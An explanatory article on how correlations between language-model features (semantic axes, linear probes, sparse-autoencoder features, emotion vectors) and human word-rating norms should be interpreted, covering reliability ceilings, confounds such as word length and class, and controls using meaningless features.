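# Meaningless features as controls on correlations between language models and human word ratings

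## Human word ratings and how models are compared with them

Psychologists measure qualities of words, such as how concrete or pleasant they are, by asking people to rate each word on a numbered scale and averaging the ratings. They call these averages norms. Researchers compare norms with numbers they take from a language model, and when the two correlate, they often conclude that the model represents the quality people rated.

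In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) found a case that makes this conclusion hard to trust. They replaced the human ratings in a standard dataset with differences in letter count, so that "bicycle" scored 2 for "taste" because "bicycle" is two letters longer. A regression predicted these differences from a model's internal numbers almost as well as it had predicted the human ratings, with rank correlations of 0.71 for the differences and 0.74 for the ratings.

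### Collecting the ratings

*The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018) is a typical set of human word ratings. In it, 829 people from the University of Glasgow community rated 5,553 English words on nine scales. The scales for arousal (how exciting or calming a word is), valence (how positive or negative it is) and dominance (how much in control it makes the reader feel) run from 1 to 9. The other six run from 1 to 7 and cover concreteness, imageability (how easily the word calls up a mental picture), familiarity, the age at which the rater learned the word, the size of the thing it names, and how masculine or feminine it seems. Each participant rated a full list of 101 or 150 words on one scale before moving to the next. Each average comes from about 33 ratings. Conde, González and colleagues (2025) later put many of the same questions to language models. In *Psycholinguistic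 Word Features*, they give the example of "bicycle", which people rated 6.81 for concreteness, and "bid", which they rated 3.42.

The nine scales overlap. Concreteness and imageability correlate at 0.91 across the Glasgow words, and valence and dominance at 0.68. A model quantity that correlates very highly with concreteness will therefore also correlate highly with imageability, so its correlation with concreteness does not show which of the two it tracks.

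*The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019) covers far more words, with ratings of 39,707 words from 3,500 online workers. It has eleven scales, each running from 0 to 5. Six concern the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concern the parts of the body used to perform actions. About 18 people rated each word for the senses and about 19 for the body parts. Most words have little to do with taste or smell, so the average word scores 0.32 for taste and 0.39 for smell, compared with 2.90 for vision.

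The dataset in the letter-count experiment has fewer words and more scales. It comes from *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation* (Binder, Conant and colleagues, 2016), in which participants rated 535 words from 0 to 6 on 65 attributes, from colour and taste to fear and social contact. In each session, one person rated one word on all 65 attributes, and the researchers averaged about 29 sessions per word. To rate a noun on taste, participants judged how far they thought of the thing as "having a characteristic or defining taste". Some attributes did not apply to some words. The researchers warned participants that they might have to decide, for example, how far a shoe is an event with a predictable duration, and told them to answer 0 or "not applicable" in such cases. Both answers were scored as 0.

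The Glasgow, Lancaster and Binder ratings are dense, meaning that nearly every word has a number on every scale. For the McRae norms, participants instead saw a noun and wrote down its properties, and the dataset records how many people, out of a possible 30, listed each property. *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features* (Chersoni, Santus and colleagues, 2021) reproduces part of the entry for "car", which 18 people said has four wheels, 11 said is expensive and 9 said is fast. A property that does not appear in a noun's list counts as zero for that noun. The 541 nouns and 2,526 properties form a table of about 1.37 million cells, of which 7,259, or roughly half of one percent, are nonzero. The Buchanan norms have the same sparse form and cover 4,436 words.

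Rank correlation is a poor measure for sparse lists because almost all the entries tie at zero. Herasimchyk and colleagues instead compared the ten properties that the regression ranked highest for each noun with the properties people had listed. They scored the overlap with F1, which combines the share of the ten that people had listed with the share of the listed properties that appeared among the ten. An F1 of 0.25 therefore can't be compared directly with a correlation of 0.74.

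### What there is to read inside a model

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. If a word has several tokens, researchers usually average their embeddings. In the base version of BERT, the Google model behind the letter-count result, the embedding of "bicycle" has 768 numbers. The model then passes the embeddings through layers, each of which recomputes them using the surrounding words. "Bicycle" therefore has one embedding at the input (layer 0), before context has any effect, and another at each later layer. The later embeddings differ between "she rode her bicycle" and "the bicycle shop closed".

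None of the 768 numbers comes with a label, and a researcher interested in concreteness has to construct something to read it from. One option is a semantic axis. *Semantic projection* (2018) describes the idea as placing words on a line between two opposites, such as "small" and "big" or "safe" and "dangerous". For concreteness, subtract the embedding of "abstract" from the embedding of "concrete" to get a direction $d$. The score of "bicycle", whose embedding is $e$, is then its position along that direction:

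$$s = \frac{e \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Words that lie further toward the "concrete" end get higher scores. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, built such axes at the input of large language models. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built them from the models' hidden states, the embeddings at later layers, and projected 360 words onto 32 axes. Calculating $s$ requires no human ratings, but the result depends on the pole words, and "concrete" is an awkward one because it is also a building material.

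A probe is a small model, usually a linear regression, that multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight and adds the results to predict a word's rating. The researcher sets the weights using the ratings of some words, then tests the predictions on others. If "bicycle" is one of the words held back, the researcher compares its predicted rating with its human rating of 6.81. Ridge regression, a common choice, penalises large weights so that the model is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. Partial least squares, which Herasimchyk and colleagues used, first reduces the 768 numbers to a few combinations (20 for the Binder ratings) and predicts from those.

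The third device is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a separate network that researchers train to rewrite an embedding as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. They hope each entry, called a feature, matches something a person can name. The list for "bicycle" might have one active feature for vehicles, another for sports equipment, and zeros almost everywhere else. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a dictionary of 12,288 features for sentences, including one for places hit hard by disasters and one for the punk band the Ramones. Other features are much harder to name. In a listing for the word "python" from *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), one feature responds most to "py" and "Python", but another responds most to "cida", "raps", "dig" and "kenn".

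### Pearson, Spearman and R²

Suppose each word now has two numbers, a human rating $x$ and a model score $y$. The Pearson correlation is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, y)}{\sigma_x \sigma_y}$$

The Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. The Spearman correlation, written $\rho$, ranks the words by human rating and by model score, then calculates the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. It is 1 whenever the two orderings agree, even if the relation is a curve.

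Pearson and Spearman correlations are usually close, but they can differ greatly on a skewed scale such as taste, where most words are rated near zero and a few much higher. For example, suppose people rate five words 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 4.5, and a model rates the same words 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 4.5. The model gets the one strongly tasting word right but puts the other four in reverse order. Pearson is 0.99, because the extreme word dominates it, while Spearman is exactly 0. Conde and colleagues found a smaller gap on the Lancaster taste and smell scales, where Pearson was considerably higher, and they recommend always computing both. They also recomputed the correlations after rounding the ratings to whole numbers, arguing that nobody perceives a difference between 1.01 and 1.02.

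Neither correlation is sensitive to a constant error. $R^2$ is, because it measures how far the predictions miss:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the predicted rating of word $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the mean of all the ratings. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 if every word is given the mean rating, and negative for anything worse than that. If a model's concreteness ratings for the Glasgow words were all exactly two points too high, its Pearson and Spearman correlations with people's ratings would both be 1, but its $R^2$ would be about −0.98, because the Glasgow concreteness ratings have a standard deviation of only 1.42.

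An $R^2$ is out-of-sample when it is computed on words that were not used to fit the weights. This matters for probes because a regression with 768 weights and 535 words can fit almost any values for the words it was trained on. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, predicted 58 word properties (ratings, response times, frequency counts) from ten models. When they shuffled the values among the words as a check, the out-of-sample $R^2$ was between −0.58 and −0.01, as expected when the values are unrelated to the words.

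A table like Binder's can also be scored in two ways, and published scores don't always make clear which was used. One can correlate predicted and actual ratings for a single attribute across the words, or for a single word across its 65 attributes. Chersoni and colleagues did both, and also ran the analysis with random vectors in place of embeddings. The random vectors scored −0.01 across words but 0.20 within words. The likely reason is that a regression with no useful input predicts roughly the average for each attribute. Some attributes are rated higher than others for nearly every word, so the predicted profile of "bicycle" somewhat resembles the real one without containing any information about bicycles.

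### The human ceiling

Thirty-three people are a sample, and another thirty-three would give slightly different averages. Write the average rating of a word as $x = t + \varepsilon$, where $t$ is what the average would be if everyone had answered and $\varepsilon$ is the error from having asked only a few. The reliability of the norm is the share of the variance in $x$ that belongs to $t$. A model that matched $t$ perfectly would still miss the error, and its correlation with the published ratings would be

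$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(t,\, t+\varepsilon)}{\sigma_t \sigma_x} = \frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_x} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

If the ratings have a reliability of 0.8, the highest correlation to expect between a model and the ratings is $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$, which is called the human ceiling. A model that correlates at 0.85 with these ratings is close to the ceiling. If the reliability is 0.97, the ceiling is about 0.98, and a correlation of 0.85 is further below it.

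A second panel of the same size would correlate with the first at 0.8, the reliability itself, rather than at the ceiling of 0.89, because its averages contain errors too. So a model can agree with a published norm better than a fresh group of people would, without any special insight into words. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) use the agreement between sets of human ratings as the standard for humanlike performance, and they put good agreement at about 0.8 or 0.9. This standard is sensible, but the agreement between two panels is lower than the highest correlation a model could reach.

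Fifty-five of the Glasgow words went through two rounds of rating, and the rounds correlated at between 0.88 (dominance) and 0.97 (valence). Taking square roots would put the ceilings at about 0.94 and 0.98. Lynott and colleagues report Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how consistently the raters of a list agree, at between 0.85 for actions of the head and 0.96 for taste. For Binder's ratings, the published figure is a correlation of 0.785 between one person's 65 answers about a word and the group's average. The square root of that figure would not give the ceiling, because the figure describes single raters and an average over 29 people is much more reliable.

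High reliability within one dataset can also overstate how well a norm agrees with others. Scott and colleagues compared their Glasgow ratings with older sets and found correlations of 0.93 and 0.95 for valence but only 0.62 and 0.66 for arousal. Arousal reliability was at least 0.88 on the repeated words, so noise among the Glasgow raters explains little of the gap. Noise in the older sets may explain more, and so may differences in the questions raters were asked. According to *Machine individuality* (2026), raters for one large arousal norm used a scale from 1 (excited) to 9 (calm), the reverse of Glasgow's. A model can match one arousal norm well and another poorly, and researchers choose which norm to use.

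### Four routes to a correlation

The most direct way to get word ratings from a model is to ask for them. Conde and colleagues gave models the instructions that the human raters had read, plus a request to answer with a number only. For the concreteness of "bicycle", OpenAI's GPT-4o gave 7 and Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B gave 4.73. Ratings can be decimals because the researchers average all the numbers on the scale, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. For example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for the answers 3, 4 and 5 give a rating of 4.3. This works at scale, as in *Machine individuality*, which covers 14 norms and a vocabulary of 107,083 words. The researcher chooses the model, the wording, whether to include example words, how to turn probabilities into a rating, and whether to train the model further on human ratings first. In the familiarity case study of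 Conde, Grandury and colleagues, further training alone raised the Spearman correlation from 0.8 to 0.9.

A model asked to rate words may have seen the published norms in training, since they are on the internet. If it reproduces the published averages from memory, it also reproduces their errors. It can then score above the human ceiling, which assumes that the errors are unpredictable. The toolbox guide therefore recommends testing on words whose ratings nobody has published yet.

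Projecting words onto an axis is the least flexible way to compare a model's internal representations with human ratings, because the ratings are not used to build the axis. Researchers still choose the opposite words that define the axis, the number of pairs to average over, the layer, and the sentence, if any, that surrounds the word.

Fitting a probe involves the same choices of layer and sentence, plus the type of regression, the strength of its penalty or the number of combinations it keeps, and the words it trains on. Tikhomirova and Wulff fed each word to the models in three ways: alone, in the sentence "What is the meaning of the word bicycle?" (with the relevant word filled in), and in 50 sentences from the web whose embeddings they averaged. A model with 64 layers plus the input layer therefore gives 195 embeddings of each word. Moving from the bare word to a word in context raised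 the median $R^2$ by 0.106, and the best layer was almost never the last one. Herasimchyk and colleagues found that earlier studies had often overfitted by keeping 50 to 300 combinations in the regression where 20 to 80 was best.

The last method is to compute the correlation between the ratings and every unit or SAE feature in the model, then report the best match. A variant uses regression to select a handful of them. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) does this with brain scans in place of word ratings, and its regressions selected an average of 18 SAE features for each voxel, a small cube of the scanned brain. Having more candidates gives these methods more chances to match the ratings: a dictionary of 12,288 features provides 12,288 chances, compared with one for a single concreteness axis.

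## What a correlation with human ratings is said to show

Suppose a researcher projects the Glasgow words onto a concreteness axis and finds that their positions correlate at 0.7 with people's ratings. Researchers use numbers like this to support at least five claims: that the feature predicts the ratings, that one can read the information out of the model, that the model encodes concreteness itself, that the model uses it, and that the model represents it as people do. The correlation alone establishes only the first. Each of the others needs further evidence, and even the best studies differ a lot in how much they supply.

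### Five claims and how they come apart

A feature *predicts* the ratings if knowing a word's score on it improves a guess at the word's rating. Any correlation too large to be due to chance is enough, even if the feature is meaningless. For example, if longer words in a dataset tend to get lower concreteness ratings, word length predicts concreteness there.

One can *read out* the information if a fixed rule recovers the quality from the model's internal numbers for words not used to make the rule. A feature can predict well and still fail this test. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 27 emotion labels, such as anger and joy, and built a vector for each from the internal numbers of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed texts carrying that label. They then fitted an arousal axis to the 27 vectors by regression. An axis fitted to the model's own arousal scores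 for the labels correlated with those scores at 0.87, and one fitted to human scores reached 0.95. But when they projected 44,728 single words onto the axis fitted to the model's scores, the correlation with human arousal ratings was at most 0.23, which is about 5% of the variance. For valence, the correlation fell much less, from 0.97 on the labels to 0.71 on the words. Sun and colleagues think arousal depends on context, which a lone word lacks. That may be right, though a regression on 27 points can also match some of them by luck. Either way, the 0.87 is weak evidence that this axis gives the arousal of an arbitrary word.

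The model *encodes* the quality if the feature follows the quality itself rather than something that usually accompanies it. The two can be told apart only on words where they disagree, and there are few such words for scales that overlap as much as concreteness and imageability. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) reports a clearer case. It searched Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, for SAE features that follow human ratings of how strongly nouns relate to time. The best one available for public inspection correlated with the ratings at 0.37. Claude Opus 4.6 described what activates this feature as "value-laden outcomes, advantages and setbacks". The feature's values could be used to guess time ratings better than chance, presumably because advantages and setbacks unfold over time, but calling it a time feature would be a mistake.

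The model *uses* the quality if altering the internal numbers that carry it would alter what the model writes. A model can contain information without using it. Chlapanis and colleagues found features in Gemma 3 4B that track human ratings on five sensory dimensions (colour, taste and smell, touch, visual form and sound). When they asked the same model to rate the same nouns on those dimensions, its answers correlated with people's at −0.09 on average. The model was able to do the rating task, since its ratings of social content correlated with people's at 0.58. So even if the features encode sensory content, the model apparently didn't use them where they would have helped most. This isn't conclusive, because the researchers recorded the features with different prompts from those used to get the ratings, and the model may use the features for other things.

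The model *represents the quality as people do* if, besides matching their ratings, it relates the quality to other qualities as they do and uses it in the same situations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 can use the information but falls short of this. When Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, its ratings were closest to people's, with an average correlation of 0.76. They also asked the models to list four properties that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, and sorted the answers into sensorimotor content, internal states and emotions, social content and verbal associations. For each category, they correlated how often people and models gave properties of that kind across the nouns. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.28 and the best model 0.38, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.97. About a third of people's properties concerned internal states, compared with 13.5%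 for Claude Opus 4.6, which gave far more verbal associations than people did.

The choice of nouns doesn't explain this difference. On the 93 nouns and three categories that both tasks share, the models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when generating freely.

The five claims do not form a strict order in which each stronger claim implies the weaker ones. A model can use a feature that encodes only a quality correlated with the rated one. For example, if an axis labelled "soft" actually encodes pleasantness, moving a word along it will still change the model's output. Evidence that a model uses a feature therefore can't replace evidence about what the feature encodes.

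### Axes built from opposite words

The axis method comes from Grand, Blank and colleagues' *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, published in its final form in 2022. They worked mainly with GloVe, an older kind of embedding that represents each word as a single list of 300 numbers, or vector, based on which words occur near it in text. To build a size axis, they took three words for each end (large, big and huge; small, little and tiny) and averaged the nine pairwise differences between their vectors. They projected 34 animals onto the axis and compared the positions with ratings from 25 people, who had placed each animal on a slider from small to large. They ran 52 such experiments in all, each pairing one of nine categories with one of 17 features.

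The median correlation was 0.47, and the results varied widely. Projecting first names onto a gender axis gave 0.94, while projecting cities onto a cost axis gave −0.15. Correcting for the unreliability of the human ratings raised the median only to 0.52, so noise in the ratings explains little of why the median is below 1.

A median correlation of 0.47 is modest, but the design makes it fairly hard to explain away. Grand and colleagues built the axes without human ratings, so the axes could not overfit the ratings. Each experiment compared words within one category, so broad differences between kinds of words, such as nouns and adjectives, can't have produced the correlation. They also tried axes made from one end only, for example from "large", "big" and "huge" without their opposites, and the median correlation fell to 0.06. If only closeness to the word "big" mattered, these axes should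 have done nearly as well as those made from both ends.

They also shuffled the items' labels 10,000 times in each experiment. In 32 of the 52 experiments, the real result was significantly better than the shuffled ones on both the correlation and the share of pairs in the right order. When they removed the items with the most extreme ratings from those 32 experiments, up to ten per category, the median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. The human ratings of the remaining items were also less reliable, which accounts for some of the fall. Four other models gave median correlations from 0.26 (ELMo) to 0.42 (BERT).

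None of these checks separates a feature from others that correlate with it. Large animals may also tend to be dangerous, for example, so a danger axis could match danger ratings partly because it tracks size. The axes for different features pointed in quite different directions. The cosine between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) averaged about 0.1, compared with 0.53 between differences belonging to the same feature. That makes it less likely that two features were simply mixed up, but it doesn't show that each axis matches only its own feature's ratings.

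Grand and colleagues claim that this knowledge is "explicitly represented" in the geometry of the embeddings, which is a claim about encoding. GloVe can hardly be said to use the knowledge, since it is a table of numbers that produces no text. Grand and colleagues point out that the embeddings, unlike people, have no access to perceptual experience. They also argue that if patterns of which words occur together contain so much knowledge of the world, then human knowledge of words does too, because humans also keep track of those patterns.

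Kozlowski and Boutyline applied the method to the middle layers of large language models. For each of 360 words, they averaged the model's activations across four prompts, one of which asked what the word brings to mind. They used layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, and built each of the 32 axes from ten pairs of opposites. The human ratings came from an online survey of 1,750 Americans, with about 24 ratings per word on each scale. Correlations between the words' positions on the axes and their ratings ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8 across scales, and were slightly higher in the smaller model.

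The study then tested whether scales that correlate in the survey also have axes that point in similar directions inside the model. For example, the scales for beautiful and soft correlate if people tend to rate the same words as both. Across all 496 pairs of the 32 scales, the cosines between the axes closely followed the correlations between the human scales.

This result is more informative than another batch of word correlations would be, because the directions of the axes don't depend on the 360 words. If the pleasant words on the list happened to be short, that could affect a correlation between positions and ratings, but not the cosine between two axes.

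However, a single quality could produce much of the match. Suppose each axis is a mixture of general goodness and something peculiar to that axis:

$$a_i = \lambda_i\, g + \sqrt{1 - \lambda_i^2}\; u_i$$

Here $g$ is the direction for goodness, $\lambda_i$ is how much of it axis $i$ contains, and the $u_i$ are meaningless directions at right angles to $g$ and to each other. All the directions have length 1. The cosine between axes $i$ and $j$ is then $\lambda_i \lambda_j$. If the human scales also share only goodness, in the same proportions, their correlations are also $\lambda_i \lambda_j$. The two patterns would match perfectly even though each axis encoded only goodness.

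The real axes probably share more than that, but it's hard to say how much. Kozlowski and Boutyline ran a principal components analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then repeats the search at right angles to the directions already found. The first three components covered more than 45% of the variance among the axes in the small model and more than 33% in the large one, compared with 9% if all the axes had been at right angles. The first component corresponded closely to positive versus negative in both the survey and the models. The second and third matched less well. When the researchers rotated the two sets of three components into their best alignment, agreement was high in all three dimensions, which suggests that the survey and the models share more than a dimension of goodness.

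A wrong-scale control would help by testing whether the soft–hard axis predicts soft–hard ratings better than the beautiful–ugly axis does. Kozlowski and Boutyline report correlations only between each axis and its own scale. They repeated the analyses on two Qwen3 models and found similar results with each of the four prompts. They report no results for shuffled ratings or random axes, and no comparison with word length or frequency, in either the paper or its appendix. They nonetheless make the broad claim that the models' representations "geometrically encode human semantic structure", which means both that the models encode this structure and that it resembles people's. They also use steering experiments to support a claim that the models use these representations.

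### Emotion vectors found without ratings

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes their procedure and repeats it on another model. The Anthropic team started with 205,200 short stories written to depict 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories depicting it, starting at the fiftieth token so that the emotion had time to become clear, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the directions along which emotionally neutral dialogues varied most, and ran a principal components analysis on the resulting 171 vectors.

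Forty-five of the emotions also appear in a set of human ratings that Russell and Mehrabian published in 1977. Across these, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81, and the second with arousal at 0.66.

This is probably the strongest kind of correlational evidence, because the human ratings played no part in choosing the directions. The first component is whatever separates the 171 emotions most, which could have been how formal the stories were or how many characters they involved. It turned out to order the emotions by pleasantness, which is much more surprising than the same correlation from a probe fitted to the ratings.

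Hollowell applied the procedure to the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which Google had not yet trained to act as an assistant, using 205,200 new stories also written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. At a layer chosen in advance, two-thirds of the way through the model, the correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. With only 45 emotions, the 95% intervals are wide (0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal), and each includes the original study's value. Hollowell also shuffled the emotion labels at random 5,000 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as high as the observed one on either axis. Hollowell notes that the original study reports no such test.

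The cross-correlations are small, at −0.13 between the first component and arousal and −0.02 between the second component and valence. They could have been larger, because even if valence and arousal ratings are uncorrelated, a feature that correlates with valence at 0.72 can correlate with arousal at up to $\sqrt{1 - 0.72^2} \approx 0.69$. The check therefore rules out the possibility that both components blend valence and arousal, but the first component could still reflect another quality that correlates with valence. One candidate is dominance, which Russell and Mehrabian also had people rate and which overlaps with valence in the Glasgow ratings. Hollowell leaves dominance for future work.

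As another control, Hollowell repeated the analysis using only the input embeddings of the words in the stories. The correlation was still 0.48 for valence, but only 0.18 for arousal. A good part of the valence correlation can therefore be explained by happy and sad stories containing different words, whose embeddings already differ. The arousal correlation seems to depend on processing in the model's layers.

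Yet arousal is also the less secure of the two findings. The correlation of 0.67 comes from components that Hollowell computed on all 171 emotions and then compared with the ratings of 45. When Hollowell recomputed the components on just those 45, arousal no longer matched the second component. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. In the earlier layers, the correlation between the second component and arousal switched between positive and negative, and it became stable only from layer 27 of 46. Hollowell had required an axis to hold up across sets of emotions and across layers, and so did not count arousal as replicated.

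A regression on several components at once matched the arousal ratings at 0.89, which suggests that the model does have information about arousal. But whether arousal is the second main axis of the model's emotion space depends on which emotions one includes. This probably explains why Sun and colleagues, who used 27 emotions, found no single component that correlated with arousal above 0.54.

Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, ran a smaller replication on two more open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They had each model write nine stories per emotion and then tested both models on both sets. Across all the layers tested, the first component's correlation with valence peaked at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. These peaks aren't quite comparable with Hollowell's figure, which comes from a layer chosen beforehand. The correlation with arousal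 depended heavily on which model wrote the stories. With Apertus's stories neither model got above 0.21, while with Gemma's stories they reached 0.45 and 0.41. Both models showed this difference, so the two sets of stories probably differ in how clearly they convey arousal.

In Gemma-4-E4B, the valence correlation fell sharply partway through the model. With one set of stories it was close to zero by layer 18, though the overall arrangement of the emotion vectors had hardly changed. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the valence information was still there and only the main direction had moved. A low correlation for one feature is therefore weak evidence that a model no longer represents a quality such as valence.

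The three studies claim different things. Sofroniew and colleagues claim that the geometry of the vectors mirrors human psychology and, based on steering experiments, that the vectors influence what Claude does. Hollowell claims only that the base model's representation of emotion has this structure, limits the claim to emotion as Claude writes it in fiction, and says that all the evidence is observational. Van der Ben and colleagues say they would need steering experiments, which they had not run, to find out whether their models use the valence direction.

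### Sparse-autoencoder features

The SAE results in *The Grounding Gap* come from Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B. Chlapanis and colleagues collected 425 nouns with extreme scores in published norms, including the Glasgow and Lancaster ratings. For each noun, they had a model write ten riddle-like sentences ending in that noun, then cut the noun off. One sentence, for "surprise", described friends jumping out of the dark on somebody's birthday. The researchers recorded which SAE features were active where the noun should come next. A feature became a candidate for a category, such as social content, if it was typically active for at least five of that category's nouns.

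They then used the 751 nouns that people had rated on 14 dimensions. This time they gave the models prompts asking for a noun's properties and recorded each candidate feature's activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For most dimensions, the best candidate correlated with the human ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. The correlations were weaker for space, quantity and time. The ratings of two panels of people would correlate at about 0.87 on these dimensions, so the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach is about 0.93. The best features' correlations are some way below that but still high for single features.

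On some dimensions, the best feature correlated more strongly with people's ratings than the model's own ratings did. This is a good argument for looking inside models. The features suggest that Gemma 3 4B contains information related to the sensory qualities of nouns, whether or not it uses that information, while its answers alone would suggest that it contains almost none.

It is much less clear what the features encode. Among those open to public inspection, the best sensory feature, which correlated at 0.58, was described as edible foods and things to do with the mouth. Such a feature would do well on taste and smell but would presumably not activate for "thunder". The best social feature, at 0.38, responded to family and kinship. The best feature for emotions and inner states, at 0.65, was described as emotional and motivational states, both positive and negative, which is much closer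 to its label.

Chlapanis and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory because it covers two models from one family. They claim that some features track the rated dimensions and that the models at least partly reflect these dimensions. They warn against treating the features as complete or fully human-like representations, and the free-generation results support this warning. They also steered the smaller model with the best features, but describe this as a sanity check.

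The researchers' main safeguard for the correlations was to take the candidate features from nouns other than the 751 test nouns, so that no feature could enter the pool because of an accident in the test nouns. But they then chose the best candidate for each dimension by its correlation on the test nouns. Neither the paper nor its appendices report how high the best match would be with shuffled ratings or randomly chosen features, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.6 to 0.8 correlations is due to the search.

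## Why features without meaning track human ratings

Searching thousands of features for the best match can produce a high correlation by luck. But some features with no bearing on a quality correlate with it even without a search and across thousands of words. For example, longer English nouns tend to be harder to picture. Such correlations arise mainly because a third property affects both the feature and the rating, or because human rating scales overlap so much that a feature related to one is usually related to several.

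### What makes a feature meaningless

A feature of a word is meaningless for a given scale if changing only that feature would leave people's ratings the same. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) applies this test to product reviews. Suppose reviewers mostly like pizza and mostly dislike sushi. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review, even though replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the review just as positive. The size of a correlation therefore doesn't show whether a feature is meaningless. Someone has to know the scale well enough to judge whether changing the feature would change the ratings.

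Random features pass the test by construction. If a researcher assigns a random number to each word in the Glasgow Norms, changing the number for "bicycle" won't change its concreteness rating of 6.81.

Features of form, such as a word's length, ending or letters, describe the word as a string. "Bike" is three letters shorter than "bicycle", but people presumably find the two about equally concrete. Word frequency is similar, because it describes how people use a word rather than what it refers to.

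A meaningful property can also be irrelevant to a particular scale. Unpleasantness is part of what "spider" means to many people, but it has no bearing on a spider's size. Pleasantness is therefore meaningless as a measure of size, though not of valence.

As the number of words grows, the correlation between a random feature and the ratings shrinks towards zero, while the ratings' correlation with length or pleasantness settles at a stable value that can be far from zero.

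A language model can represent a feature even if it is meaningless for a scale. In the 16 models that *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) covers, a word's tokens reveal its first letter, its last letter and its most frequent letter. But a linear probe on the same tokens predicted the word's length no better than a guess based on which letters it contains. When the task was to give the length and the prompt included three worked examples, the probe's accuracy at the position of the answer was 0.383 above that baseline. The models seem to compute length when a task requires it rather than store it with the word.

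Results on letters also depend on the type of probe and the question. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) used a flexible network to identify the character at each position in a token, because a linear classifier could not extract characters from the embeddings.

A model's embeddings can predict a word's letter count even if nothing in them counts letters. According to *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026), embeddings carry information about token length, and length is related to meaning because short words tend to be common function words (such as "of") while longer ones are often rarer content words. An embedding that separates function words from content words therefore contains some information about length.

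### Shared causes

Two properties of words can correlate because both are related to a third, such as word class. English verbs are typically longer than nouns. Suppose they are also rated as more abstract, and that in a list of half nouns and half verbs, word class correlates at 0.7 with letter count and at 0.6 with abstractness. Suppose also that nothing else links letter count to abstractness, so that within each word class, long words are no more abstract than short ones.

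Write $c$ for word class, $L$ for letter count and $A$ for abstractness, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

$$L = 0.7\,c + u, \qquad A = 0.6\,c + v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are whatever else affects length and abstractness. By assumption, they are uncorrelated with $c$ and with each other. When the two expressions are multiplied and averaged over the words, every term containing $u$ or $v$ averages to zero, which leaves

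$$r_{LA} = 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$$

Suppose the words average 6 letters (standard deviation 2) and are rated 4 points for abstractness on average (standard deviation 1.4). The verbs then average 7.4 letters and 4.84 points, and the nouns 4.6 letters and 3.16 points. Someone who knows only that a word has ten letters can guess that it is probably a verb and so is probably rated above 4. The guess will be right more often than not, although length has no effect on abstractness.

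The same arithmetic applies to anything a researcher finds inside a model. A unit that responds to every verb and nothing else would correlate at 0.6 with abstractness in this list. A noisier unit, which correlates at 0.8 with word class, would correlate at 0.48 with abstractness and 0.56 with letter count. If the researcher tested the noisier unit only against abstractness ratings, it would look like a fairly good abstractness feature.

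When several shared causes are uncorrelated with each other, their products add up, and products with opposite signs can cancel. For example, function words such as "the" and "of" are short and highly abstract, so including them in a list would weaken any tendency for longer words to be more abstract.

### How closely form and use follow the ratings

The correlations in real vocabulary are similar in size to the one in the example. *Arbitrary Symbolism in Natural Language Revisited* (Reilly, Westbury and colleagues, 2012) reports a correlation of −0.36 between imageability and the number of speech sounds in a word, across about 2,877 English nouns. Word class can't explain this correlation, because every word is a noun.

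Reilly and colleagues point to two other shared causes. English took many of its abstract nouns from Latin and its descendants, while its concrete nouns more often have Germanic roots, and the two groups differ in their sounds and stress. English also builds abstract nouns by adding prefixes and suffixes to concrete ones, such as "enlightenment" from "light". Prefixes are ten times more likely in abstract nouns than in concrete ones, and suffixes are four times more likely.

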